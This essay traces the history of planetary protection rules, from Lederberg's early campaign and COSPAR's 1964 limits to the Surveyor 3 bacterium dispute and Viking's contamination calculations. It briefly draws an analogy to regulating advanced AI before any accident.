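# Planetary protection: contamination rules written before any known harm, and what they suggest for AI

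## What planetary protection is and what "no observed harm" means

Planetary protection is the practice of limiting biological and organic contamination between Earth and other worlds. A spacecraft that leaves Earth carries microbes and organic chemicals with it, and one that returns may bring back material nobody has studied. Scientists began asking for limits on both in the 1950s, before any craft had reached another world. At first they spoke of contamination or spacecraft sterilization. "Planetary quarantine" became the accepted term in the mid-1960s, and "planetary protection" gradually replaced it from the late 1970s. *From Contamination to Sterilization to Quarantine to Protection* (Rummel and Coward, 2022) traces the move away from "quarantine" mainly to a 1969 regulation that let an officer of NASA, the United States space agency, arrest and confine anyone "extraterrestrially exposed",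 a power well outside a space agency's business.

Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another world, for example on the wheels of a Mars rover. Back contamination means bringing extraterrestrial material to Earth that might harm the planet's life or environment.

Planetary protection is mainly the work of three bodies. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a non-governmental scientific body founded in 1958, maintains the international policy, which countries follow voluntarily. NASA turns that policy into requirements for its own missions. The United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is the forum where countries negotiate space law, including the 1967 treaty whose clause on harmful contamination underlies the policy.

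The current version of that policy (COSPAR, 2026) has two aims. The back contamination rules are meant to protect people and ecosystems on Earth from any hazard in returned material. The forward contamination rules are meant to keep missions from compromising the scientific study of how life, and the chemistry that leads to it, began. In *When Biospheres Collide*, a history of NASA's programs, Meltzer (2011) quotes Perry Stabekis, a contractor who served on the staff of every NASA planetary protection officer up to that time, as saying, "It's strictly to protect science."

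Some people find COSPAR's stated aims too narrow. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1980 that if Mars has life, even if only microbes, humans should leave the planet alone. Robert Zubrin and Richard Wagner, who want people to settle Mars, reply that Martian microbes would deserve no more consideration than the ones we kill on Earth without a thought. The dispute bears on what counts as harm. If Earth bacteria wiped out Martian microbes after biologists had finished studying them, Sagan would have called it a catastrophe, but preventing it would fall outside COSPAR's stated aims.

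In planetary protection rules, bioburden is the number of living microorganisms on or in a spacecraft. Engineers cannot count them all, so they estimate the number by counting spores. Biologists use "spore" to mean the tough, dormant form that some microbes take, but the rules define it as any microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows in a standard laboratory culture.

### Rules written before an accident

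Many safety rules follow a disaster. The *Titanic* had lifeboat places for roughly half the people aboard when it sank in 1912, and about 1,500 died. Two years later an international convention required places for everyone. Its drafters knew what had gone wrong and how many people it had killed, and they could work out what more boats would cost. Officials could later check whether fewer passengers drowned.

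An anticipatory rule is one that people adopt before the harm it is meant to prevent has ever occurred. The people writing it have no wreck to examine and no death toll to weigh against the expense. Governments drafting rules for advanced AI before any major accident are in a similar position.

Without observed harm to point to, the case for planetary protection has relied heavily on analogy. Cassie Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, cites examples from Earth in her foreword to Meltzer's history. Fleas brought the Black Death to Europe in the 1300s. European explorers infected the peoples of the Americas, and several civilizations collapsed before the Europeans had learned much about them. More recently, zebra mussels and purple loosestrife have damaged ecosystems and economies far from their origins.

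These disasters show that moving organisms around can do enormous damage. But none of them involves a spacecraft, and in every case the invader and its victims shared the same basic biochemistry, as all known life does. They don't show whether an organism with a separate origin could infect or outcompete anything on Earth. John Rummel, Conley's predecessor at NASA, concedes in the preface to the same book that "we really have no data to address these questions". The analogies give a reason for caution, but we can't use them to estimate the rate of harm per mission, which anyone would need to know to say how strict a limit should be.

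### What has happened and what has not

Nobody has observed any harm from contamination, but that does not mean contamination has never happened. *SOTERIA*, a 2020 proposal by Lee, Boston and colleagues to retrieve spacecraft debris from the Moon, states that every craft sent there has carried living microorganisms. *A Lunar Microbial Survival Model for Predicting the Forward Contamination* (Schuerger, Moores and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at about 46 billion cells and spores at the moment of contact.

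Most of those died quickly. In a model by Schuerger and colleagues, ultraviolet light, heat, vacuum and radiation sterilize a spacecraft's outer surfaces within one lunar month. Deep inside the hardware, only the vacuum kills spores, removing around 4.5% of those remaining each lunar month.

Living spores have almost certainly reached Mars, though the evidence is indirect because nobody has ever brought a lander back to examine it. COSPAR limits how many spores a Mars lander may carry, but the limit is not zero. Rummel and Coward add that no spacecraft is likely to be truly sterile, because some microorganisms feed on the solutions that technicians use for cleaning.

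Microbes that arrive alive may still not multiply. Saxena, Bertone and colleagues (2026), in *Potential survivable niches for microbial life on the lunar south pole*, compared the temperature and ultraviolet light at the Moon's poles with the tolerances of five kinds of microbe that commonly travel with astronauts. They found that some could survive for days across sizeable areas, and that all five could survive for more than a week in parts of the permanently shadowed ground. The surviving cells would be dormant, and the team does not expect them to grow, mainly because the Moon has no stable atmosphere and so no liquid water at the surface. COSPAR likewise calls the probability that Earth microbes will proliferate on other worlds "extremely low", though it allows that hospitable pockets may exist.

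"No observed harm" means that nobody knows of a search for life that Earth microbes have spoiled, or of any returned material that has damaged a living thing on Earth. Doctors watched the Apollo 11 crew for weeks and found no sign of an infection from the Moon.

Some harm could go unnoticed. Earth organisms could overrun the traces of native life on Mars before any instrument reached them, and later investigators would find only Earth organisms, or nothing. Scientists could also make the opposite error, a false positive, by mistaking an Earth organism for native life. COSPAR warns that such a mistake could keep a returned sample locked in containment and lead to needlessly strict rules for every later mission. Saxena and colleagues point out that even dead cells may complicate later studies. Back contamination could also go unnoticed. Rummel wonders in his preface whether Martian life might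 be so alien that neither Earth's organisms nor its human defenders would notice it.

All of this depends on whether investigators can tell where a microbe came from. They have had one good chance to try this, on an object that had spent years on another world.

### The Surveyor 3 camera

NASA decontaminated its Surveyor probes but did not sterilize them. One of them, Surveyor 3, landed on the Moon in April 1967. On 20 November 1969 the Apollo 12 astronauts Charles Conrad and Alan Bean walked over to it, cut off its television camera and put the camera in a cloth bag that zipped shut but did not seal. The bag travelled home in the Apollo cabins, where the air carried the crew's bacteria. In Houston, staff heat-sealed the camera inside two plastic bags and stored it until January 1970.

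Investigators then took 33 samples from 11 places on and inside the camera and incubated them in nutrient broths. Bacteria grew from only one sample, a cubic millimetre of insulating foam from between two plates of the circuit boards. The growth appeared on the fourth day and was *Streptococcus mitis*, a harmless bacterium that lives in the human mouth and throat. In NASA's *Analysis of Surveyor 3 material and photographs returned by Apollo 12* (1972), F. J. Mitchell and W. L. Ellis estimated that the foam had held between 2 and 50 cells or clumps of cells. They concluded that someone had probably deposited the bacteria before launch, perhaps in a droplet of saliva, and that the cells had survived 31 months on the Moon in a freeze-dried state.

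The investigators' reasoning was more careful than its later reputation suggests. Even fewer than ten fresh cells of the same strain grew within 24 hours, so the four-day delay looked like the slow recovery of freeze-dried bacteria. When the investigators added fresh cells to broth containing clean foam, no tail formed. The foam was in one of the hardest parts of the camera to reach, and they had sampled at least 10,000 times as much exposed surface without finding anything. They argued that contamination from the cabin air should have left several species scattered all over the camera.

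Other evidence in the same NASA volume suggested the opposite. M. D. Knittel, M. S. Favero and R. H. Green tested a piece of the camera's cable in a sealed glove box and found nothing alive. They included sterile dummy pieces to detect any contamination they introduced, and ran the same procedure on an unsterilized cable from Earth, where 30 of 40 samples grew bacteria. These controls showed that their method could detect microbes without adding them. They also opened spare Surveyor cameras that had been stored on Earth for a year or more. The interior surfaces they sampled were sterile, including the foam under the circuit boards. If bacteria had died out in that foam in storage, they were unlikely to have survived in the same foam on the Moon.

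Sampling the camera's interior for microbes before launch could have settled the matter, but no one did so because no one expected the camera to come back.

The survival story spread anyway. Conrad said in 1991 that he had always thought the bacterium was the most significant thing anyone had found on the Moon, and in 1998 NASA was still describing the case on a website as a microbe's first documented journey from Earth. Doubts circulated less widely. Oberg (1996), in *Caution! Moon Bugs Mistake?*, passed on a third-hand account from Leonard Jaffe, the Surveyor project scientist, who said a member of his staff had seen a "breach of sterile procedure" at just the moment that would explain the positive result.

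Better evidence came from archival 16-millimetre film of the original sampling, which Rummel, Allton and Morrison tracked down in Maryland and describe in *A Microbe on the Moon?* (2023), the slides of a 2011 talk. Mitchell and Ellis had written of surgical caps, masks and sterile gloves. On the film, the workers wear short-sleeved scrubs that leave their arms bare. Their shirt tails hang above the workbench, where they could pump out particles from under the clothing. Just before the foam sampling, one worker leaned his upper body into the ventilated hood to inspect the far side of the camera at close range. The team then turned the camera round and took the foam from the side he had been facing. Those were the last samples of the session, so no later swab could show whether he had contaminated the surfaces nearby.

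Rummel and colleagues also object that the camera team had no negative control for its sampling procedure. Mitchell and Ellis reported that their implements and broths grew nothing when tested alone, but they had no sterile dummy camera to take apart in the same way, the kind of check the cable team had made. Routine tests had also found *S. mitis* on the Apollo 12 crew.

The film undercuts two of the original arguments, though it does not prove that a worker contaminated the foam. The foam was no longer protected once someone had breathed near it, and the clean results elsewhere came from before he leaned in. The four-day delay and the tail are still unexplained. Even so, contamination on Earth is much more likely than survival on the Moon. *S. mitis* does not form spores and tolerates heat poorly, and the inside of the camera may have reached 70°C on the Moon. In a passage quoted by the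 news site Inside Outer Space, Schuerger and colleagues also call contamination during processing after the return "the most likely explanation", although their own model allows for survivors. At the rate they give for deep interiors, roughly a quarter of any hardy spores would have survived Surveyor 3's stay.

The case is a small false positive. It did little damage because everyone recognized the organism as a human mouth bacterium, so nobody mistook it for lunar life. A less familiar organism would be harder to trace to Earth. Rummel and Coward mention one, *Tersicoccus phoenicis*, that biologists have found only in spacecraft assembly clean rooms. A mission looking for life on Mars would face the same question that the camera team could not answer, but the stakes would be higher and the mission might well have no film to consult. Rummel and colleagues therefore recommend that missions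 take a microbial inventory before launch.

### Why an absence of harm settles so little

The lack of observed harm is weak evidence about whether the rules were needed, because we would expect it both if the rules worked and if there was never any danger. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mission to Mars had a 1% chance of doing serious harm without the rules and a 0.01% chance with them. The chance of no serious harm after 50 missions under the rules would be 99.5%, compared with 100% if there had never been any danger.

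Even 50 missions with no precautions would have about a 60% chance of causing no harm under the same assumption. If investigators would notice only one harmful event in ten, the chance that they had noticed nothing rises to 95%. The Surveyor 3 dispute suggests that a low detection rate is a reasonable concern.

Comparing missions that went to the same kind of place without the same controls would help show whether the controls prevented harm. Missions to the Moon allow a partial comparison. Tens of billions of microbes have landed there on craft that weren't fully sterilized, and no one has found any sign of growth. But the Moon's surface is airless and dry, so this is weak evidence about Mars or an ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa.

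Knowledge of the target has been more useful. By 1966, three years before Apollo 12 and with almost no record of missions to go on, NASA had relaxed its strict precautions for the Moon. Its stated reasons, which Mitchell and Ellis quote in the NASA volume, were that the lunar surface had turned out to be inhospitable to Earth life and that any surviving contamination would probably stay where it landed.

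## How scientists set the first limits, 1957 to 1964

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. By May 1964, scientists from both sides of the Cold War had agreed on numerical limits on contaminating other planets, before any spacecraft had landed on one.

Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for his work on bacteria, did the most to start this. On 6 November 1957, the eve of the Russian Revolution's fortieth anniversary, he had dinner in Calcutta with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. There was a lunar eclipse, and several guests hoped that the Soviet Union would celebrate the anniversary with a shot at the Moon. According to Meltzer, Haldane wondered whether the shot might be a thermonuclear bomb. In a recollection printed in *On Mars*, a NASA history of the planet's exploration, Lederberg said that the evening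 made him think hard about how far politics would outweigh science in space.

He circulated memoranda on contamination to his colleagues and won over the US National Academy of Sciences. In February 1958 the Academy's council urged scientists to plan their studies with great care, so that early missions would not "compromise and make impossible forever after critical scientific experiments". Its president, Detlev Bronk, left the next step to the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, so that nobody would have to persuade the rest of the world to accept an American proposal.

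The council set up a Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration, known as CETEX, which met in The Hague in May 1958 under the Belgian biochemist Marcel Florkin. Its members estimated that the Moon's atmosphere weighed only 10 to 100 tons, so the exhaust of a single landing rocket could alter it, and a nuclear explosion could spread radioactive products over the entire surface. They did not expect Earth microbes to grow on the Moon. Mars seemed to offer water, nitrogen, carbon oxides and sunlight, so they recommended sterilizing any craft that might land there, on purpose or by accident, and considered similar precautions for Venus. They also wanted a code of conduct for space research, but said they lacked the data to write a specific one. CETEX met once more, in March 1959, and then handed its work to COSPAR, which the council had founded the previous October.

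### Sterilization becomes American policy

Lederberg thought CETEX had not gone far enough. In February 1959 he convened WESTEX, a group of scientists from West Coast universities that included the chemist Melvin Calvin, the geneticist Norman Horowitz and a young Carl Sagan. An eastern counterpart, EASTEX, had met slightly earlier but dealt almost entirely with the origin of life. Peavey (1959) circulated Lederberg's account of the first two WESTEX meetings, *Report by Joshua Lederberg on the Problem of Extraterrestrial Contamination*, to the Space Science Board, the Academy committee that advised NASA. Lederberg conceded that many members had probably come to the first meeting with some amusement, but the group concluded that rigorous decontamination of space probes was essential and feasible.

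A smaller group met under Lederberg at Stanford University on 8 July 1959 to consider how to sterilize space probes. In the Space Science Board's *Minutes Ad Hoc Group on Space Probe Sterilization* (1959), Lederberg distinguishes infection, in which microbes grow and spread, from pollution, a deposit large enough to matter even if nothing grows. The group compared three methods. Heat was effective but would damage some components. Ethylene oxide gas could penetrate porous materials, rubber and most plastics, but not sealed parts. Radiation was a possible last resort for sealed parts that heat would ruin.

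The group had no measurements of how contaminated a probe was, but judged that sterilization would be "relatively simple", given care in production and a final treatment with gas. It said engineers should try to sterilize every probe, including those bound for the Moon. NASA accepted the advice, and in October 1959 Abe Silverstein, its director of space flight programs, told its laboratories to sterilize any payload that might hit a celestial body.

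The scientists behind this policy had something to gain from it. In the letter reporting on WESTEX, Lederberg also asked for $6,000 a year for its meetings and at least $10,000 for exploratory experiments, and his Stanford laboratory later received more than $500,000 from NASA to study how to find life elsewhere. The people judging the risk were largely the people whose experiments the rules would protect, though that does not make the argument wrong. Lederberg himself described the reports that such groups wrote for NASA as reputable but biased, since only enthusiasts were likely to take part.

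### The argument from irreversibility

The case for sterilizing Mars probes depended on the harm being permanent, and it had several steps.

The Stanford group began by assuming that microbes could reach Mars alive. This was plausible because laboratories already preserved bacteria in a vacuum. But the group acknowledged that the far lower pressure of space might kill them, and asked for a satellite experiment to find out.

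The next premise was that some of the survivors could multiply. The best evidence for this is in the Space Science Board's *Space Probe Sterilization* (1963), which stated that some Earth microbes were known to survive simulated Martian conditions. But survival did not show that they could grow, and the simulations were only as accurate as the astronomy they were based on. In 1964 scientists put the surface pressure on Mars at 10 to 80 millibars and carbon dioxide at 5 to 30% of the atmosphere. The true figures are about 6 millibars and 95%. Lederberg had also mistakenly told the board in 1959 that infrared measurements by the astronomer William Sinton had given "virtually conclusive evidence" of vegetation on Mars.

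Microbes that multiplied on Mars might then spread across the planet. A study group that COSPAR convened in Florence in 1964 illustrated this with a single organism that divides every 30 days. After eight years and about 97 doublings, it would have some 10²⁹ descendants, roughly as many bacteria as there are on Earth. The group called this a simple example and stated that it assumed no deaths and no competition from native life. The example also requires unlimited food, and it gives no evidence that microbes on Mars would meet these conditions.

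If Earth microbes spread on Mars, the instruments of the day could not tell them from Martian ones, because life detectors looked for material with the properties of known organisms. Nobody knew how to clean a planet once microbes were growing on it.

In COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*, the Florence group argued that missions to search for life had to come first, because an unsterilized geology probe could ruin a later search for life, while a search for life would do little harm to later geology. This argument was strong, and it did not depend on Mars having life. A lifeless Mars would still preserve the chemistry that comes before life, which organisms on Earth have long since consumed or altered. The group therefore held that the same standard should apply however likely native life was, unless scientists could firmly rule out both native life and the growth of Earth organisms.

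Engineers and physical scientists objected early. In July 1959 Leslie Meredith of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center asked how clean a probe needed to be, given how much larger a planet is, and what good it did to clean the outside if the insides of the transistors stayed dirty. A few days later his colleague John Townsend wrote that scientists did not know enough to say whether space exploration posed any danger of contamination. He was right, but advocates of limits could reply that waiting for proof meant risking the contamination they wanted to prevent.

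Horowitz gave some support to sterilizing outbound spacecraft but thought the fear of back contamination was overblown. To cause harm, Martian microbes would have to exist, be dangerous to people, get past quarantine, and resist treatment. He considered each of these improbable, and he would gladly take the combined risk to see Martian soil brought to Earth in his lifetime. Europeans, he argued, would have approved Columbus's voyages even if they had known that the crew would bring back syphilis, because the gains were so large. Lederberg answered that modern methods and some patience would allow both exploration and safety. Aaron Novick, another WESTEX member, replied angrily that a new disease could be far worse than syphilis, citing the myxoma virus, which had at first killed 99% of Australia's rabbits.

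They disagreed about how to weigh a tiny probability against an enormous loss, and neither side had data that could settle it. Also, if sterilizing an outbound probe made it more likely to break, scientists could lose the data that sterilization was meant to protect. NASA ran into this problem with its lunar probes. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, later built a model that counted losses from both contamination and failed probes, and found evidence that the requirements might be too strict.

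### Ranger and the easing of the rule for the Moon

Ranger was a series of lunar probes that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built in the early 1960s. Silverstein's order came too late for the engineers to design the spacecraft around it. Then Charles Phillips and his colleagues at the Army's biological laboratories found living microbes sealed inside capacitors, resistors and other parts straight from the factory. Sterilizing gas could not reach these microbes, and a crash on the Moon might release them.

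JPL therefore heated the components to 125°C for 24 hours. Hotter or longer treatment often broke electrical equipment, and gentler treatment left some organisms alive. George Hobby, the JPL biologist in charge, had estimated that about 85% of the electronic components would survive the treatment. Technicians then spent eight or nine months assembling the craft, testing it and repeatedly taking it apart, which let microbes back in. They cleaned it with alcohol and, shortly before launch, filled the nose cone with ethylene oxide for 11 hours. Jim Burke, the project manager, ranked reliability first and sterilization fourteenth among 16 competing requirements for Ranger.

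The first five Rangers all failed. Ranger 1 entered too low an orbit in August 1961, and Ranger 2 failed at launch that November. In 1962 Ranger 3 missed the Moon by 23,000 miles, Ranger 4 went out of control and hit the far side, and Ranger 5 lost power. Officials and journalists blamed sterilization for at least some of these losses.

Only Rangers 3, 4 and 5 had gone through both the heat and the gas. Rangers 1 and 2 had not, and they also failed, but the comparison is of little use because they never got far enough to show how unheated equipment would have performed on the way to the Moon. The effect of heat on individual parts was a better reason for suspicion. *Comments and Recommendations Concerning an Operational Policy*, an undated policy paper, advised against high temperatures for Ranger because tests had shown that they aged components. Heating may well have contributed to the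 failures, but it was not Ranger's only problem. Ranger 6, launched in January 1964 after NASA had abandoned the heat treatment, reached the Moon with cameras that did not work.

NASA told JPL to stop heating Ranger components in November 1962 and made the change official in September 1963. The new policy was meant only to protect the Moon from "widespread or excessive contamination". A month earlier, the Space Science Board had recommended making lunar probes about as clean as a hospital operating room. It thought engineers could reach that level by choosing parts that were sterile inside and treating surfaces with chemicals. The board still wanted to protect the deep lunar subsoil, where it thought life was least unlikely, and asked for a sterile drill to sample it.

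NASA's official reason for relaxing the lunar sterilization rule was the Moon's inhospitable surface, but CETEX had pointed that out in May 1958, before NASA imposed the rule. By 1962, the situation had changed mainly because complying had become harder. Sterilization was suspected of contributing to a run of expensive failures, and President Kennedy had promised to land astronauts, who would bring their microbes with them. American and Soviet probes had also already hit the Moon, so it could no longer be kept completely sterile. For Mars, where none of this applied, the board asked for the highest priority and warned against a race to be first.

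### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

If engineers could not guarantee a sterile spacecraft, they needed to know what chance of contamination was acceptable. In 1962, Leonard Jaffe of JPL, later the Surveyor project scientist, reckoned that a microbe released on Mars was almost certain to grow, so the limit had to apply to the chance of one getting there. He also estimated that the best sterilization methods then available could reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to about 1 in 10,000. A NASA conference that July adopted the figure as a goal for planetary flights.

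Jaffe's limit for Venus shows how much such limits depended on guesses about growth. He put the chance that a microbe would find suitable conditions there at 1 in 1,000. Dividing the 1 in 10,000 goal by that figure gave a maximum allowed chance of 1 in 10 that living organisms would be released into the planet's upper atmosphere.

COSPAR took up the question in Florence in May 1964. Its study group had eight named members, including Sagan, who drafted its report; Lawrence Hall, who ran NASA's quarantine program; and the Soviet microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii. The group wrote that sterility was absolutely desirable, but that the degree of sterilization had to depend on a judgement of acceptable risk so that exploration would not become "impossibly difficult". It chose a total risk for about a decade of landings, estimated the biological and engineering factors, and used these values to calculate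 the limit for each spacecraft. The group called its values conservative but did not list them in the report.

An article by Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman illustrates the reasoning. The article was the basis for the Florence discussion, according to *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which was written after a NASA meeting in December 1965. Sagan and Coleman wanted a 99.9% chance of completing a large program of biological experiments before contamination spoiled it. In the published version, which the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* summarizes, the program had 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. They described their numbers as tentative and invited readers to substitute their own.

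With those figures, 30 unsterilized craft that each had a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting Mars would together have about a 0.09% chance of at least one impact, just inside the 0.1% allowance. Sixty landers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying an organism, would have about a 0.6% chance of carrying at least one, six times the allowance. Even without counting the flybys, the lander limit would meet the goal only if fewer than one in six such organisms escaped and multiplied. Jaffe had put the chance of growth, apart from the chance of escape, at nearly one.

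What engineers could achieve probably influenced the limit for landers, though no document proves it. People were already citing 1 in 10,000 as the best engineers could do two years before the Florence group derived the same figure from acceptable risk, and the group noted that its limits were "attainable by known means". Those means were mainly dry heat, because gas could not reach the inside of solid parts and radiation strong enough to kill microbes damaged components. The inputs to the calculation were also so uncertain that the group could have defended a range of answers. The flyby limit depended less on sterilization, because navigators could meet it by aiming the spacecraft away from the planet at first and correcting its course later.

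COSPAR adopted two limits in 1964 in its Resolution 26. The first was a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that a single viable organism would be aboard any craft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere. The second was a chance of 3 in 100,000 or less that an unsterilized flyby or orbiter would accidentally hit the planet. The limit of 1 in 1,000 that some later accounts date to 1964 comes from the 1969 revision and refers to the chance of contaminating a planet over the whole period of biological exploration.

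COSPAR's advisers had also proposed that the United Nations declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve" and that countries send only flybys there for the time being. They were stricter about Venus than Jaffe was. Its surface was probably too hot for life, but the evidence was indirect and life in the clouds was still possible, so the Florence group recommended the same standard for Venus as for Mars.

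A mission could show that it met the lander limit only by calculation. Checking directly that fewer than 1 in 10,000 spacecraft carried a living organism would have meant testing tens of thousands of them.

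## From a contamination formula to mission categories, 1964 to 1984

COSPAR's 1964 limit for landers covered only the chance that a living organism was aboard. A microbe sealed inside a transistor counted the same as one on the outside, and engineers did not have to ask whether either would grow. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) explains how the limit was set. Sagan and Coleman had counted the organisms that a lander released onto the surface. The COSPAR group in Florence knew so little about how microbes might escape over several decades that it counted organisms aboard instead. Each member present gave a best estimate for every factor, and the group discussed the estimates until it settled on a limit of 1 in 10,000.

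*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards* found two flaws in the analysis behind that figure. First, Sagan and Coleman had used base-10 logarithms where their equation called for natural logarithms, which made their limits two or three times too loose. Second, COSPAR's lander limit was too strict. With Sagan and Coleman's other estimates, landers would have used up their half of the allowed risk only after about 555 launches. For a more believable 30 launches, the same goal permitted a limit nearly 20 times looser.

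### The formula

In 1967 a COSPAR committee meeting in London worked out a calculation that included escape and growth. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, sets out the version NASA used, and the National Academies give a more compact one:

Pc = N0 × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

- Pc, the probability of contamination, is the chance that Earth organisms carried by the mission will grow on the target world.
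- N0 is the number of living organisms on the spacecraft before sterilization.
- R is the fraction left after sterilization.
- PS is the chance that an organism survives the flight and the descent.
- PI is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, which is close to 1 for a lander and tiny for a well-aimed flyby.
- PR is the chance that a surviving organism gets out of the hardware alive.
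- Pg, the probability of growth, is the chance that one living organism released on the target world will multiply there.

Engineers did the calculation separately for microbes on surfaces, in the joints between parts and inside solid materials, then added the results. Strictly, the product is the average number of organisms that would grow, and it approximates a probability only when it is far below 1.

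Researchers could measure some of these factors. JPL exposed microbes to the vacuum and temperatures of a simulated flight for up to 180 days, but too few died for anyone to rely on the effect. Boeing engineers seeded pellets of spacecraft material with microbes, then smashed some pellets at high speed and sandblasted others to see what escaped. NASA used such results to specify chances of release ranging from 1 for microbes on exposed surfaces to 1 in 10,000 for those buried in solid material.

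Nobody could measure Pg. Laboratories tried to grow microbes in simulated Martian conditions, but Hall calls the results inconclusive because no one knew how much water would be available to microbes on Mars.

### A limit for each planet

In 1969 COSPAR set a limit on Pc itself. Missions were to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the period of biological exploration, when the planet must stay uncontaminated so that people can search it for life. The limit covered every mission by every country.

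A lander carrying 30 spores would have broken the 1964 rule, but it could have met the 1969 objective if the spores were unlikely enough to grow.

COSPAR gave each country a share of the risk. The American share was 4.4 in 10,000 for each planet (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981, *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*). NASA's quarantine officer divided it among missions according to how many flights the agency expected. Viking, NASA's 1975 mission to look for life on Mars, had two launches, each carrying an orbiter and a lander. Each launch received 1 in 10,000, so together they took about 45% of the American share for Mars.

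These allocations depended on forecasts of the number of flights. If planners expected more flights, each mission got a smaller share and had to be cleaner, even if nothing about the spacecraft or the planet had changed.

People have defined the period of biological exploration in several ways. Sagan and Coleman measured it by the number of experiments, and wanted 1,200. In 1967 Light and colleagues assumed 64 flights toward Mars between 1966 and 2000, after which astronauts would take over. COSPAR's 1969 objective used a fixed period of 20 years, ending in 1988. By 1981 NASA had put off further exploration of Mars until the 1990s, so COSPAR's period would have ended before exploration resumed.

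COSPAR now sets the period for Mars at 50 years from each spacecraft's launch. For icy worlds, nearly round bodies with an outermost layer of mostly water ice, the period is 1,000 years from the start of this century. The Mars rule avoids a deadline that passes before the search is finished. But because every launch starts a new 50 years, there is no longer a fixed period during which the total risk from all missions must stay under a limit.

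### How one guess decides the answer

Viking's numbers show how the formula worked. The simplified version here covers only the spores on the lander's surfaces. To be as cautious as possible, it sets the chances of surviving the flight, reaching Mars and escaping all at 1.

Suppose the lander starts with 300,000 spores, the figure later rules use for Viking before sterilization. Heating reduces the number by a factor of 10,000, leaving 30. NASA set Pg for Viking at 1 in a million, which gives a Pc of 3 in 100,000, within the allocation of 1 in 10,000. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars*, which treated each way spores could escape separately, estimated 6 in a million for each lander.

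Changing only Pg gives very different answers:

| Pg | Pc without heating | Pc after heating | Most spores allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Growth almost certain | 3 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 in 10 | 3 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in a billion | 1,000,000 |

If Pg is 1 in 10,000, even the heated lander exceeds its allocation thirtyfold. If Pg is 1 in 10 billion, the lander meets its allocation without heating, and its Pc equals the one Viking achieved by heating. All three values of Pg appeared in official American advice or policy during the 1970s.

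An error in Pg changes the amount of heating less than these figures might suggest. At a fixed temperature, each equal period of heating kills about 90% of the remaining microbes, so a tenfold error adds or removes only one period. According to the critique, 15 periods would be enough even for a hypothetical 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil. Its author therefore doubted that counting microbes on real spacecraft was worth the effort. The calculation assumes that microbes keep dying at the same rate down to the last survivor, an assumption the author also questioned. Even so, whether a spacecraft was heated at all mattered a great deal to engineers whose components failed in the heat.

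### The 1967 dispute over escape and growth

Norman Horowitz, who had earlier played down the danger of Martian germs, came to doubt that Earth germs threatened Mars. In 1967 he published a paper with R. P. Sharp and R. W. Davies arguing that microbes trapped inside a lander would almost never escape, and that those that escaped would almost never grow. If they were right, a lander could carry far more microbes, and engineers would need to sterilize only its surfaces.

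Their argument about escape was partly about wind. Calculations put the strongest Martian winds at 80 to 160 kilometres an hour, while they estimated that sand grains would start moving only at 145 to 250. Even in deserts on Earth, erosion removed less than a millimetre of lucite, a fairly soft plastic, every few decades. On growth, they considered Mars geologically inactive, so volcanic heat would not create warm, wet places.

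Sagan and colleagues replied that the two ranges of wind speed were too uncertain to tell apart, and that astronomers had often seen yellow clouds that looked like blowing dust. They also thought the chance of a lander crashing on the first missions was probably at least 1 in 10, and pointed out that microbes survive the impact of the shells and grenades used in germ warfare. Over a few decades, a lander would also go through some 14,000 temperature swings of about 100 degrees, and nobody had tested what that would do to it.

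On growth, they cited experiments in which microbes grew with liquid water available for only 15 minutes a day. Laboratory work by Sagan suggested that thin films of water formed in the Martian tropics each morning. They defended Sagan and Coleman's estimate of 1 in 100 for Pg and said it might be too low, because later missions would choose the places where microbes were most likely to grow. This was a good point, since an average for the whole planet is a poor guide to the risk from a lander sent to its wettest spot.

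The main disagreement was over what to do while the numbers were so uncertain. Sagan and colleagues thought that each of the disputed probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. They would not treat a combined risk of 1 in 100 as zero "when the stakes are very high", and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the standards. (They gave the same answer to a second paper, which argued for looser American rules because Soviet probes might already have contaminated Mars.)

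Putting the burden of proof there makes sense if a mistake would be permanent, but it can also keep a limit in place indefinitely because nobody has the data to challenge it. As a partial solution, Sagan and colleagues suggested sending flybys and orbiters first and using their findings to revise the requirements for landers.

Later orbiters photographed enormous volcanoes and planet-wide dust storms on Mars, which showed that Horowitz and his colleagues had been too confident about the geology and the wind. But the Viking landers found a surface even more hostile to Earth life than scientists had expected, and estimates of Pg fell far below the 1 in 100 that Sagan's side had defended.

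### Ten orders of magnitude

A graph in the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) shows that estimates of Pg for Mars varied by a factor of 10 billion between 1964 and 1978.

New data explain only part of this. In 1970 the Space Science Board listed the conditions that a hardy microbe would need at roughly the same time, including enough available water, at least half an hour a day at 0°C or above, nutrients and shelter from ultraviolet light. The board's best estimate of Pg was 3 in a billion, with less than one chance in a thousand that the true value exceeded 1 in 10,000. Yet Hall reports that the board's review that July recommended using 1 in 10,000. NASA chose 1 in a million for Viking.

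So officials had three figures from about the same time, and the highest was more than 30,000 times the lowest. In the simplified example, a figure of 3 in a billion would have required engineers to cut the number of spores by a factor of 9. The figure of 1 in a million required a factor of 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 would have required 300,000. NASA's choice was more cautious than the board's best estimate, and it was why the entire lander had to be sterilized with heat.

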